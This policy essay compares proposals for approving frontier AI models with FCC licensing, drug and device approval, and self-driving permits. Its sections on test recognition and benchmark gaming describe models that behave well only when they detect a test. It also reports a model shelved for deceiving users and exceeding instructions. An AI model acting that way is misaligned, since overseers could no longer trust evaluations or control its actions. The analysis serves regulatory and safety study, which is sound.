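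A drunk-driving law needs a threshold so that police officers don't have to decide how drunk is too drunk, and an agreed test so that drivers don't dispute every reading. A criterion also needs a link to harm, because without one it can be enforced on everyone without protecting anyone. The FCC used a criterion that lacked this link to choose the owners of radio stations for almost three decades.

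### Comparative hearings

From 1927, the US government had to license the airwaves according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". When several applicants wanted the same licence, the regulator held a comparative hearing. Each applicant argued that it would make the best use of the frequency, and other interested parties could give evidence for or against the applicants. *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study by Bazelon, Beider and Moore for the Congressional Budget Office, explains that the standard meant different things for different services. For television it might include the programmes an applicant planned to show, and for mobile phones it might mean having the money and skill to build a network quickly. In a dispute over Phoenix that Judge Robert Bork reviewed, the Federal Communications Commission had given one phone company a preference because its network would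 cover a larger area and more people.

An administrative law judge heard the case first. Losing applicants could appeal to the FCC's Review Board, then to the commissioners and then to a federal court. For the first cellular phone licences, the FCC tried to save time by holding the hearings largely on paper. Tollin and Kirk report in *The Comparative Renewal Process* that applicants in the 30 largest markets still waited an average of 752 days for a permit. It took 304 days for an application to reach a hearing, 210 to finish collecting evidence, 92 to get an initial decision and 146 to get the permit.

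Companies also had to defend licences they already held. When rivals challenged one broadcaster's stations in Miami and Jacksonville, its staff reviewed 14,000 pages of records to answer one of 299 written questions. The FCC itself called comparative hearings "unacceptably complex, costly, and slow".

Bazelon and colleagues point out that when several applicants at a hearing were competent and solvent, the public interest standard gave the FCC no way to choose between them. Critics thought the FCC then chose based on trivial differences or political favouritism.

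### The score that the court struck down

For radio and television stations, the FCC increasingly relied on whether the owners promised to manage the station themselves, which it called "integration". In 1947 this was a mild preference for cases in which the applicants were otherwise equal. In 1965 the FCC declared it important in itself, and it later worked out a score for each owner who planned to manage the station:

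score = 10,000 × share of ownership × (weekly hours ÷ 40)²

A sole owner who promised to work 40 hours a week scored 10,000 points, one who promised 37 hours scored 8,556, and one who promised 36 scored 8,100. The FCC treated a lead of 1,250 points as clear, and no amount of local knowledge or broadcasting experience could overcome it, so an applicant who promised 37 hours would lose to one who promised 40. The winner might sell the station a year later for several million dollars.

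Susan Bechtel applied for an FM station in Selbyville, Delaware. Her signal would have reached 21% more people than the winner's, but she was the only one of four applicants who didn't promise that the owners would run the station. She lost in 1989 and took the FCC to court. Judge Stephen Williams's opinion in *Bechtel v. Federal Communications Commission* (1993) describes the other applicants' promises. Best friends who owned a company together swore not to consult each other about the station. Wealthy retirees said they would move to small summer towns in Delaware where they had no connections.

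The FCC usually took such promises at face value and did little to enforce them. One year after going on air, a winner had to report any departure from its plan, but it faced no penalty unless it had lied about its intentions. It could then sell the station to an owner who had no plans to work there. Investors without a vote were also left out of the score, so one applicant got full credit although its only managing partner had paid $10 for a 10% stake in the business.

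The court ruled that the preference was arbitrary and capricious. In 28 years, the FCC had gathered no evidence that the preference produced any of its claimed benefits, and it didn't know how long winners kept their promises. The score, which the FCC had defended as objective, applied a threshold and a formula to a quantity that applicants reported about themselves, and nobody had shown that this quantity led to better radio.

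Williams doubted that any published criteria for a good broadcaster would stay useful. Applicants would adopt or fake the listed traits to please the FCC, and the traits would then stop predicting anything. An owner who offered to work at a station was probably keen on radio until the FCC began to favor such owners, after which almost everyone offered. Economists call this general problem Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it.

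### Lotteries and auctions

By 1993 the FCC had stopped using hearings for most mobile phone licences. In the early 1980s Congress had let it choose among qualified applicants by lottery, on the theory that any of them would be acceptable. Lotteries need hardly any criteria, so they attracted speculators. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licences, and some winners resold theirs for tens of millions of dollars. Hazlett, in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum*, credits the lotteries with taking politics out of the choice of licensees but thinks they left much of the waste.

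Congress authorised auctions in 1993, and the first began in July 1994. After the Bechtel ruling, the FCC froze its remaining comparative cases, and in 1997 Congress extended auctions to commercial broadcasting, as the FCC noted in a later order.

| Method | Average days to a licence | Example of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative hearing | 720 | 4 for one radio station in Selbyville |
| Lottery | 412 | More than 5,000 applications for 30 cellular licences |
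| Auction | 233 | 30 bidders for 99 mobile phone licences |

The averages come from a letter to Congress by the FCC (1999), which was promoting its own auctions. According to RCR Wireless News' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*, they run from application to award, so they exclude the time the FCC spent writing each auction's rules. The FCC estimated that the whole process, from the first proposed rules to the winners' payments, took about one and a half to two years. Auctions moved much of the work to before anyone applied, which is the trade-off Kaplow describes between rules and standards. Even so, RCR Wireless News' *GAO* reported that the Government Accountability Office later judged auctions "quicker, less costly, and more transparent".

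Hausman (1997) estimated that regulatory delay in introducing mobile phones cost consumers close to $100 billion, with more than $25 billion of it in a single year. Kwerel and Williams's *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum* cites an earlier estimate of more than $86 billion for the whole economy. Neither is an estimate for the hearings alone. Davis's *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services* attributes the gap of more than a decade between the first proposals and a working service to legal and competitive pressures as well as regulation. The hearings took about two years, so most of the delay must have had other causes.

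Some auction winners also failed to keep their promises. In one sale reserved for small businesses and firms owned by women or members of minorities, the FCC let winners pay over ten years. The bids totaled about $10.2 billion, but two winners defaulted immediately, and the second-largest bidder later sought bankruptcy protection while owing $1.3 billion.

Even a perfectly run auction doesn't measure safety, because it selects the company that expects to profit most from a licence. If a government auctioned the right to release a frontier model, the winner might be a developer that had saved money on safeguards, because other people would bear most of the damage from a cyberattack. The FCC could ignore this problem in its spectrum auctions because it handled the main harm, interference, through separate technical rules that applied whoever won. Engineers can at least measure interference,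 even when they disagree about it, as they did over the satellite company Ligado's plans for a network near the frequencies used by GPS.

Reviewers of AI models also have an easier job than the FCC had in one respect, because they can approve every model that is safe enough and don't need to rank applicants. The hearings are therefore stronger evidence against vague standards and untested scores than against officials' ability to judge a product.

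### Where drug-style approval fits

Drug regulators had decades to learn how to judge products. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell asked whether approval like that for drugs could work for frontier AI, and concluded that the conditions for it might not yet exist but could develop.

One difficulty is defining the product. Critics say existing legal definitions of risky models cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. The company that trains a model may also not be the one that offers it to users. A business that builds a model into its own service can change the risks by adding tools or weakening the safeguards, yet it usually knows less about the model than the developer and is less able to test it. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators might want to approve what both companies do.

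Criteria also depend on people's ability to imagine what could go wrong. Carpenter and Ezell describe a tendency to treat the worst harm on record as the worst harm possible. They also warn against the opposite mistake of adopting the strictest possible rule just because somebody can imagine a model ending the world. An AI regulator has to avoid both mistakes without the large samples and familiar harms that guide drug reviewers.

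The harm may also spread beyond the people who choose to use the product. A dangerous model can help one user attack millions of strangers, while a dangerous drug mostly hurts the patients who take it. A national criterion binds only the developers its regulator can reach, and a developer in a country with weaker rules can build a similar model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international agreement matters far more for AI than for drugs. They add that identical rules everywhere would leave regulators with fewer experiments to learn from.

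However, some facts favour case-by-case approval. Frontier models are expensive to train, which keeps the number of developers small, and they are trained in large data centres whose owners can notice the training. Drug approval also began before most of its present methods existed. The first federal drug law, in 1906, gave officials no veto over new medicines, and the standards for clinical trials developed alongside pharmacology and statistics.

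One product of that learning was the surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. In some fields, the FDA now approves most or all new drugs on such evidence. For example, it may look at whether a tumour shrinks instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. Researchers still disagree about when to rely on surrogates, but they can compare them with what later happened to patients.

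Tests of frontier models are surrogates too. Testers can't count the cyberattacks a model will cause, so they measure how well it breaks into practice systems. They don't have a long record connecting the scores to later harm, and the tests are hard to check because there have been few AI catastrophes. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that waiting for the record to grow is dangerous, because the worst harms might come first.

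### Principles first, rules later

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, propose a way to regulate while that knowledge is missing. Lawmakers would start with broad principles, for instance that frontier systems should be "safe and secure". As regulators learned more, they would replace many of these with specific rules, such as a fixed procedure for testing dangerous capabilities.

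Close supervision would make up for the initial vagueness. Before deploying a system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices, and they would need wide discretion to correct bad practices.

Schuett and colleagues expect that detailed rules written too early would require the wrong things and give developers, who employ many of the leading safety researchers, less reason to look for better methods. They also think it is much easier to judge whether a company's precautions are adequate than to prescribe them.

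They want some requirements to be specific. Regulators can already specify what information developers must report, and state laws in California, New York and Illinois have since done so. They say they would favour more rules if good safety measures already existed and lawmakers could describe them, if researchers outside the companies could innovate as well as those inside, or if legal certainty were a key aim. American nuclear regulation went in the opposite direction, starting with concrete rules and later adding principles.

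The plan would give regulators the most discretion in the years when they knew the least. Schuett and colleagues recognise that regulators lack expertise and call for governments to build it urgently. They also assume that frontier developers are rich enough to cope with uncertainty. Anthropic survived losing Fable 5 for 19 days, but uncertainty can change what a company builds even if the company survives it.

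The FCC's experience suggests another risk, that regulators may make their rules more precise but no better informed. Between 1947 and the 1980s, the FCC's loose preference for owners who managed their own stations became a formula, though the agency learned nothing along the way. Schuett and colleagues recommend roughly the same progression from loose standards to specific rules. For it to work with AI, regulators would have to write down what they expected each model to do, then check what it did after release.

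### How well current tests predict risk

AI laws most often classify models by the computing power used to train them. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which set a threshold of 10^26 operations, but the governor vetoed it that September. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, found no research showing that models above this threshold were especially likely to be dangerous. The bill's supporters had chosen the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

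The threshold began to look dated almost immediately. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that spends time reasoning before it answers. Its gains came from this reasoning, not from a huge increase in training. A smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly below the threshold but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. California nevertheless used the same number in SB 53 a year later.

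Even counting the operations is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include failed training runs, or the computing used to generate artificial training data. States could answer differently, so the same model might be covered in one and exempt in another. A developer near the threshold would have good reason to pick the counting method that kept it below.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead base coverage on a company's characteristics, such as its yearly spending on AI research. Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act have since combined spending with computing power. This approach is a sensible way to decide which companies a regulator should watch, but the regulator can't use it to decide which of their models to approve.

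Tests of what a model can do measure something closer to the harm, but their results depend heavily on the test conditions. All three GPT-5.6 models, for example, did much better at cyber tasks when they had more time to reason. A criterion for cyber capability would therefore have to specify how much reasoning time testers should allow, and an attacker willing to pay for more could still get the model to do more than the testers had seen.

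Capability thresholds can also go out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 was below OpenAI's "critical" level of cyber risk in June, and Astra had reached it by early September. A threshold meant to trigger extra scrutiny is working as intended when a model reaches it, but if the law had made this one the limit for release, officials would have had a few weeks to choose between raising the limit and banning the next generation of models.

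Fable 5 is an even more awkward case. If the law had allowed the sale of any model in which expert testers found no universal jailbreak, Fable 5 would have passed. Yet three days later the government imposed export controls on it over a narrower technique. Either the criterion would have been too weak or the export controls were unnecessary, and nobody could settle which without an agreed scale of severity.

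### Models that recognise a test

In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell wrote that advanced models might behave better in tests than in real use. By 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* said that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. This problem is worse for a binding criterion than ordinary measurement error, because running more tests doesn't fix it.

Suppose a model behaves harmfully in a share p of real situations. It recognises a share r of the trials as tests and behaves perfectly in those, while in the rest it acts as it would in real use. The rate that testers measure is then

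m = (1 − r) × p.

If p is 2% and r is 80%, testers measure 0.4%. A law that allowed up to 0.5% would entitle the model to approval, although its true rate was four times the limit. Raising the number of trials from 1,000 to 100,000 would only make the 0.4% estimate more precise. Testers could correct the result if they knew r, but a model's output doesn't always show that it has recognised a test.

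Good and bad test results deserve different weight. A model that breaks into a well-defended practice network has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability, may have held back, or may have been used badly by the testers. A criterion that requires officials to examine a model more closely is therefore easier to write than one that requires them to approve it. Even a bad result needs to be compared with what other models can do, as Anthropic argued when it found that weaker models could do what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do.

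### Published tests and secret ones

Whether preparing for a published test helps the public depends on what the test covers. If it covers many kinds of jailbreak, training a model to pass it probably makes the model safer. A developer can pass a test for a single jailbreak by fixing only that one. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocks the Amazon technique almost every time, but that is little evidence of how it would handle the next technique.

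Test questions can also leak into a model's training data, so that the model scores well on a safety test because it has seen the answers. On tests of dangerous abilities, a developer wants a low score. It can get one by making the model less able to attack computer networks, for example, which is what the regulator wants, or by training the model to refuse only the benchmark's tasks, which makes the test useless.

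The best argument for the classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409 is that a developer can't train a model to fail particular tasks without knowing what those tasks are. But a model may still detect that it is being tested, because a secret task can still look artificial.

Secret criteria make it harder for developers to comply. If developers can't find out what a test measures or what score would count against them, they can't decide during training how much safety work to do. They learn whether they did enough only at the end, when changes are expensive. A secret criterion may bind the official who applies it, but to the developer it looks much like case-by-case judgement.

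Driving examiners publish the skills they test but not the route. An AI authority could similarly publish the abilities it measures, the threshold and the time a model gets to reason, while keeping the individual tasks secret and replacing them regularly. It would need to run the tests on its own secure systems, as the August framework reportedly envisages, because a developer hosting the model could otherwise record the questions. A developer could still aim for a score just below the published threshold, so the authority would need enough varied tasks to make faking a low score difficult.

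Outside researchers would also need a way to check whether the scores predict anything. Bechtel could challenge the integration score because the FCC had published the formula, and she could ask for an example of even one winner who had kept the promise to manage a station. If a benchmark is fully classified, a developer cannot challenge its formula, and the government could use a bad benchmark for years without anyone outside finding out.

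## Effects on safety investment

A developer that can't find out what score it needs still has to decide how much safety work to do. Economists have studied this problem in negligence law, where courts require people to take "reasonable" care and decide afterwards what was reasonable. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) showed that this uncertainty can make people either more or less careful than they should be. Later writers usually cite their 1986 article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*.

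Uncertainty about the standard can weaken the incentive to take care, because someone who takes little care may escape the penalty. It can also strengthen the incentive, because each extra bit of care raises the chance of avoiding the penalty altogether. This second effect is strongest when a narrow failure is penalized as heavily as a bad one. Calfee and Craswell found that if the penalty instead started at zero and grew with the size of the shortfall, uncertainty would only reduce care. Refusing a model usually penalizes narrow and bad failures equally, because a developer loses its launch whether it just missed the standard or made no effort.

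### A worked example

Suppose approval is worth 10 to a developer and each unit of safety work costs 5. The authority will approve the model if the developer has done at least a minimum number of units. The developer doesn't know this minimum but believes it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ. A larger σ means more uncertainty.

If the developer does s units of work, its chance of approval is Φ((s − 1)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its expected profit is

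10Φ((s − 1)/σ) − 5s.

When the developer knows that the required level is 1, it does exactly one unit and earns 10 − 5 = 5, because any less would earn nothing and any more would be wasted.

When it doesn't know, it keeps adding safety work until a little more would cost as much as the improved chance of approval is worth. With φ as the height of the bell curve, that point is where

(10/σ) × φ((s − 1)/σ) = 5.

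The developer then has to check whether this level of work beats doing none at all.

| σ | Safety work | Chance of approval | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (level known) | 1.00 | 100% | 5.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 98% | 3.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.48 | 83% | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 8% | 0.77 |

With a little uncertainty, the developer leaves a safety margin. At σ = 0.5 it does nearly 1.5 times the average requirement and still has a 17% chance of refusal. At σ = 0.7 the equation gives 1.36 units of safety work, which would bring a 70% chance of approval but an expected profit of only 0.16, less than the developer would expect from doing no safety work and hoping for approval. The best level of safety work drops abruptly from about 1.45 to zero when σ rises just past 0.6.

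The 8% chance comes from the left tail of the bell curve, where the authority would have approved the model with no safety work. This result is partly due to using a normal distribution, but an authority worried about falling behind a foreign rival might also approve a model with no safety work.

Case-by-case approval doesn't always produce a large σ, and publishing the criteria doesn't reduce it to zero. OpenAI met with officials for a month before its GPT-5.6 preview and presumably learned something about what they wanted. With published criteria, a developer may know the exact pass mark but not how its model will score on a noisy test. Calfee and Craswell point out that random errors in measuring someone's conduct affect marginal incentives in the same way as an uncertain standard.

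The developer and the public can both gain from a clear rule, even a stricter one. At σ = 0.5, the developer expects a profit of 0.91 and the public gets 1.48 units of safety work. If the authority instead published a firm requirement of 1.8 units, the developer would earn 1.0 and the public would get 1.8 units. Baker and Raskolnikov use similar reasoning in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* to explain why large, well-advised companies will accept less favourable rules as long as they are clear.

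### Stricter standards, longer delays and bigger prizes

An authority that wants more safety work might raise its standard. If the developer knows the standard, raising it from 1 to 1.2 raises the work from 1 to 1.2. But when the standard is uncertain (σ = 0.5), the same increase in the average requirement makes the developer give up, and its safety work falls from 1.48 to zero. Calfee and Craswell also found that tightening a vague standard can reduce compliance, although in their model this happens through gradual adjustment and not because anyone gives up.

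Delay can have a similar effect. In the earlier example of a model with four months at the frontier, a 30-day wait cost a quarter of the profit, which would lower the value of approval from 10 to 7.5. A developer that knows the standard would still do one unit of safety work, and at σ = 0.1 it would do 1.19, but at σ = 0.5 it would no longer do any. A slow review therefore reduces safety work much more when the criteria are also unclear.

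These collapses depend on safety work being expensive relative to the value of the launch. If approval is worth 100 instead of 10, the developer does 2.54 units of safety work even at σ = 0.7, about two and a half times the average requirement. This may be closer to the situation of a leading developer with a flagship model, because another month of testing costs little compared with the revenue at stake. A small company, or a large one with a minor model, is more likely to give up.

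Safety work beyond what officials require isn't necessarily wasteful either. If their standard is lower than the public interest requires, a developer that exceeds it may end up closer to the right level. The model can't show whether this is so, because it includes the value of approval to the developer but not the harm to everyone else.

### Other reasons to spend on safety

In the example, approval is the only reward for safety work, so the developer would do none without an approval regime. Real developers also worry about lawsuits, their reputation with customers and, in many cases, the harm itself. Suppose these concerns make each unit of safety work worth 2 to the developer, whether or not the authority approves the model. The net cost of a unit then falls from 5 to 3, and at σ = 0.7 the developer does 1.79 units instead of none. These concerns are too weak to produce any safety work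 on their own, but they are enough to stop the developer from doing no safety work and hoping for approval anyway.

Medical devices provide some evidence that other motives matter. Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* found that when the United States deregulated some devices, severe adverse events did not increase overall, and they declined for mature technologies and where manufacturers faced more liability. Rogers reads this as a sign that liability and standards applied after sale can substitute for review before it. This would probably work less well for frontier models. Unlike a patient with a faulty implant, the victim of a cyberattack may not know whom to sue, because they may never learn which model the attacker used. The damages from a catastrophe could also exceed everything the developer owns.

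The example also assumes that all safety spending reduces risk. If some of it only helps a model pass the test, an approval regime could increase reported safety spending without reducing risk.

The developer in the example cares only about average profit, but Calfee and Craswell show that people who dislike risk are more inclined to take excess care, because they will pay more to avoid a large loss. A company whose next funding round depends on one launch might behave this way.

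### The value of waiting

The analysis so far assumes that the developer must choose before learning the standard, but it may be able to wait. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) explains why waiting can be worth paying for when the money spent can't be recovered.

Pindyck's example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $100 this year. From next year the price will be either $150 or $50, with equal chances, and will then never change. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected revenue is worth $1,100 today, so building now earns $300:

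−800 + 1,100 = 300.

The company could instead wait a year and build only if the price rises. It loses a year's sales but avoids being stuck with a factory that makes cheap widgets:

0.5 × (−800/1.1 + 1,500) ≈ 386.

Building now is profitable, but waiting is worth $86 more. *The New Option View of Investment* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1995) is a non-technical introduction to the idea. In an earlier and more general model, *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), it can be worth waiting until a project's expected benefits are twice its cost.

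Much safety spending is hard to recover. A developer can't resell a safety classifier built for one model, or recover the staff time spent on a report that no one requested. Pindyck also counts new employees as partly irreversible investments, because hiring, training and firing them is expensive. But a developer can reuse general research on how models work, whatever the authority decides.

The same logic applies to the approval example if the developer can resubmit. Suppose it can submit a model with no safety work, learn exactly what the authority requires, do that work and launch after a delay that reduces the value of approval by a quarter. With vague criteria (σ = 0.5), it can expect to earn about 2.7 this way, three times what it would earn by doing the work first. With clear criteria (σ = 0.1), it can expect only 2.5, compared with 3.77 for doing the work first. Vague criteria therefore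 encourage developers to use the review to find out the minimum safety work required, rather than doing the work beforehand as clear criteria encourage them to do.

Safety work that starts after the review may also be worse. Developers can still add a classifier to a finished model, but changing what the model learned in training is much harder. If waiting leads developers to add more classifiers and make fewer careful choices during training, the same spending will buy a different kind of safety.

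Pindyck adds that waiting is worth less when delay is costly. In the approval example, if the delay cost 60% of the value of approval, the developer would again do the work first. Frontier developers lose money quickly while they wait, so they have more reason than most companies to spend early. But unlike the owner of a widget factory, they can also postpone the safety work while they keep working on the model.

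Pindyck concludes that governments wanting more investment may do better to offer stability and credibility than tax incentives. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, apply a similar argument to AI. They find mixed evidence on the effects of regulation itself, but report that uncertainty about the rules discourages investment more consistently, especially among smaller firms. They study innovation rather than safety, though, and a developer that holds back from building a powerful new model may be reducing risk.

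Discretion can also encourage investment. *Rule versus Discretion* (Montagnes and Wolton, 2017) models a company deciding whether to enter a new market before anybody knows how much harm its product will do. Under a rule, the government fixes the level of regulation in advance. Under discretion, an official sets it after learning about the harm.

If a company is sure to face some regulation and is unsure only how much, discretion can be better for investment than a rule. This happens when the official's demands grow more and more slowly as harm increases, because the average burden is then lighter than the burden a rule would impose for average harm. If the company is unsure whether it will be regulated at all, a rule can be better. An official can't demand less than nothing from a harmless product, so nothing offsets the heavy demands on a harmful one. A regulator writing a rule can allow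 for this by setting a lower requirement for every case.

A frontier developer in 2026 was unsure whether its model was covered and what officials would ask for. Montagnes and Wolton's result suggests that a fixed rule would be more useful for settling the first question than the second. But they studied decisions to enter a market, and decisions about safety work may not follow the same pattern.

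### What happened with medical devices

The most useful measurements of how unclear criteria affect companies come from medical devices. Ariel Dora Stern, then at Harvard Business School, studied FDA approvals of devices from 1977 to 2007, including heart stents and silicone breast implants. Her sample had 847 approvals in 249 product categories, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

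Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) reports that the first company to seek approval for a new type of device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than companies that followed. Earlier studies of drugs had found that pioneers were approved faster. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* quotes Stern's explanation that drugs are "a relatively homogeneous category of products", which regulators have handled for decades. Devices vary much more, and frontier models are probably more like devices in this respect.

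Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was. The delays were mostly due to procedural problems rather than reviewers needing time to understand a new technology. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that the FDA wasn't sure how to assess the results of different studies, and companies weren't sure which data to collect.

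Stern then looked at nine devices for which the FDA had published formal guidance on what an application should contain and how the agency would evaluate it. Approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months.

MedWrench's *Two Eminent Reasons to Speed Device Approvals* gives Stern's estimate that the wait cost a company that went first about $6.7 million, or about 7% of the roughly $94 million needed to bring a high-risk device to market. The wait also seems to have affected which companies went first. In a 2014 summary of the research, *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern reported that the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers.

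The finding on guidance offers some support for clearer AI reviews, but it rests on only nine devices, and the FDA chose when to publish. It presumably wrote guidance once it had learned how to judge a device, and by then its reviews might have become faster even without it. The pattern among small firms also has more than one possible explanation. Companies short of money may avoid going first because of the regulator, or because they can't afford the research that a new type of device requires.

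Stern also measured waiting times and market entry, not how much companies spent on device safety. A developer that knows which tests to run can skip those nobody will look at, so clear guidance might reduce spending while making the remaining tests more useful.

The guidance also came too late to help the pioneers. If every frontier model is in some sense a pioneer, guidance written for one may not suit the next. However, the FDA's documents explained what to submit and how reviewers would assess it, and such instructions can stay useful for longer than a pass mark. The US government could publish similar instructions for frontier models without revealing its classified benchmark.

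### What AI developers have done

Nobody has been able to measure how much an approval regime raises or lowers a frontier AI developer's spending on safety. The reviews of 2026 can't be used to measure this either, because they began when models, revenues and perceived dangers were all changing quickly.

Safety spending would be difficult to measure. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so accountants could reasonably count the cost as safety spending or as product development. California's transparency reports don't have to include how many people worked on safety or how much computing power they used. A better measure might be the staff hours and computing power a developer uses to test each model for dangerous capabilities, before and after submitting it. An authority could ask for those figures in every review.

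The two reviews in the summer of 2026 show that official pressure can change what a developer does, but they don't show by how much. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what its changes cost. Anthropic aimed its new classifier for Fable 5 at the technique that had prompted the export controls, which is what the worked example predicts for a developer that waits to learn the standard and then meets it. But Anthropic had also tested its safeguards at length before the launch, when no rule required it to.

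OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that developers have motives for safety besides gaining approval. On 28 September, after a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, the company confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company regarded as high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

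OpenAI gave up a valuable launch because of its own standards when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. By contrast, the developer in the worked example would never withhold a model that the authority might approve, because it has already paid for the safety work and loses nothing by applying.

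The federal framework might not have stopped a developer from releasing this model, even if the developer had worked only on what the government tested for. The classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409 measures cyber capability, whereas Jain's complaints were about honesty and staying within instructions.

Still, the decision doesn't prove that OpenAI put safety ahead of profit. A model that deceives its users and goes beyond its instructions is a poor product for a business that wants to leave it working unsupervised. OpenAI may also have feared lawsuits, or export controls like those imposed on Anthropic in June. Shelving the model also cost OpenAI less than it would have a few months earlier, because GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale that same month and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna had followed the week before. A company would face a much harder choice if its only competitive model failed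 the company's tests.

OpenAI also set the bar itself and could have lowered it. Outsiders can't tell how far below the bar GPT-6.1 Astra fell, or whether the company has quietly released other models that came just as close to it. They first learned of this case from a newspaper.

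## Effects on where developers build, test and launch

A developer that dislikes a country's approval regime may be able to move some of its activities to other countries. It chooses separately where to employ researchers, train models and test products, and which customers get them first, though debates often treat location as a single decision. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have their headquarters in San Francisco but train models in data centres in other states.

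Developers can avoid only some rules by moving. The EU's AI Act applies to any general-purpose model on the European market, whoever made it, and the European Commission can restrict access to that market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer that moved from Paris to San Francisco would still have to comply if it wanted European customers. But if France required a licence to train a large model there, a developer could train in Norway and still sell in France.

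| Decision | Rule that affects it | How a company can avoid the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where to do research and training | Limits on training in the country | Train elsewhere and still sell there |
| Where to test | Permits for tests in public places | Test in another state or country |
| Where to launch first | Approval before sale to local customers | Postpone or give up those customers, or change the product |

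Approval before deployment is a condition of market access, so one would expect it to affect launches much more than laboratories.

### Uber's move to Arizona

The best-known case of a company moving its tests to avoid a permit is Uber's move of its self-driving cars from California to Arizona. California requires a permit to test self-driving cars on public roads. In December 2016 Uber began offering rides in San Francisco without one, arguing that its cars didn't need a permit because they couldn't drive themselves continuously. Within hours, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) threatened legal action. According to Ratchet+Wrench's *Uber Moves Self-Driving Fleet to Arizona* (2016), 20 other companies were already testing with permits.

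A week later the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars, saying it had issued them improperly because the cars weren't marked as test vehicles (Schneider, 2016, *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations*). The next day Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, which required no special permit (Somerville and Sage, 2016, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*). Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed them with "open arms and wide open roads" (quoted by IBTimes UK).

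A company can leave a jurisdiction because it objects to the rules, even when the criteria are clear and approval is quick. Uber moved its self-driving cars from San Francisco to Arizona even though the California DMV said it could issue a test permit less than 72 hours after receiving a complete application, according to The Register's *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona* (2016). Uber objected to having its cars classed as autonomous, and the permit also required companies to report crashes and the occasions when a human had to take over.

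The move was also smaller than it looked. Uber had been testing in Pittsburgh for months and kept engineers in San Francisco. While loading its cars onto trucks, it told The Register that it remained "100 per cent committed to California", and in March 2017 it accepted a California permit.

On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped its tests everywhere, and eight days later Governor Doug Ducey suspended the company from testing in the state. In May Uber closed its Arizona operation and laid off about 300 people. Federal investigators later found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. They also blamed Uber's weak safety management and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

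California also allowed tests with a single safety driver, so the crash could have happened there. Arizona had made it easy for Uber to start testing, but that did not protect the company after the crash. The governor suspended Uber's tests 15 months after inviting the company in.

Most of Uber's competitors had accepted California's terms. By the spring of 2018 more than 50 companies held test permits there, although permits were cheap and some holders hardly drove. Waymo, Google's sister company, kept its headquarters in Mountain View, California, but opened its first driverless service to the public around Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. California didn't let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023. Regulation probably explains part of the nearly three-year gap, but San Francisco's hilly, foggy, crowded streets are also harder to drive on than Phoenix's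 wide, dry ones.

### Permits in California and Texas today

California's current rules, which the DMV finalised on 28 April 2026, have three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. For an ordinary car, a company must complete 50,000 autonomous miles at each testing stage before moving on. Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles per stage, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that heavy trucks need up to 500,000 miles.

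California publishes the number of miles it requires, so a company can work out how long the driving will take. If it has 20 cars that each cover 100 miles a day, it needs 25 days for 50,000 miles and 250 days for 500,000. Because mileage measures experience rather than safety, applicants must also describe their safety case. The DMV reviews this using its own judgement, sometimes with outside experts.

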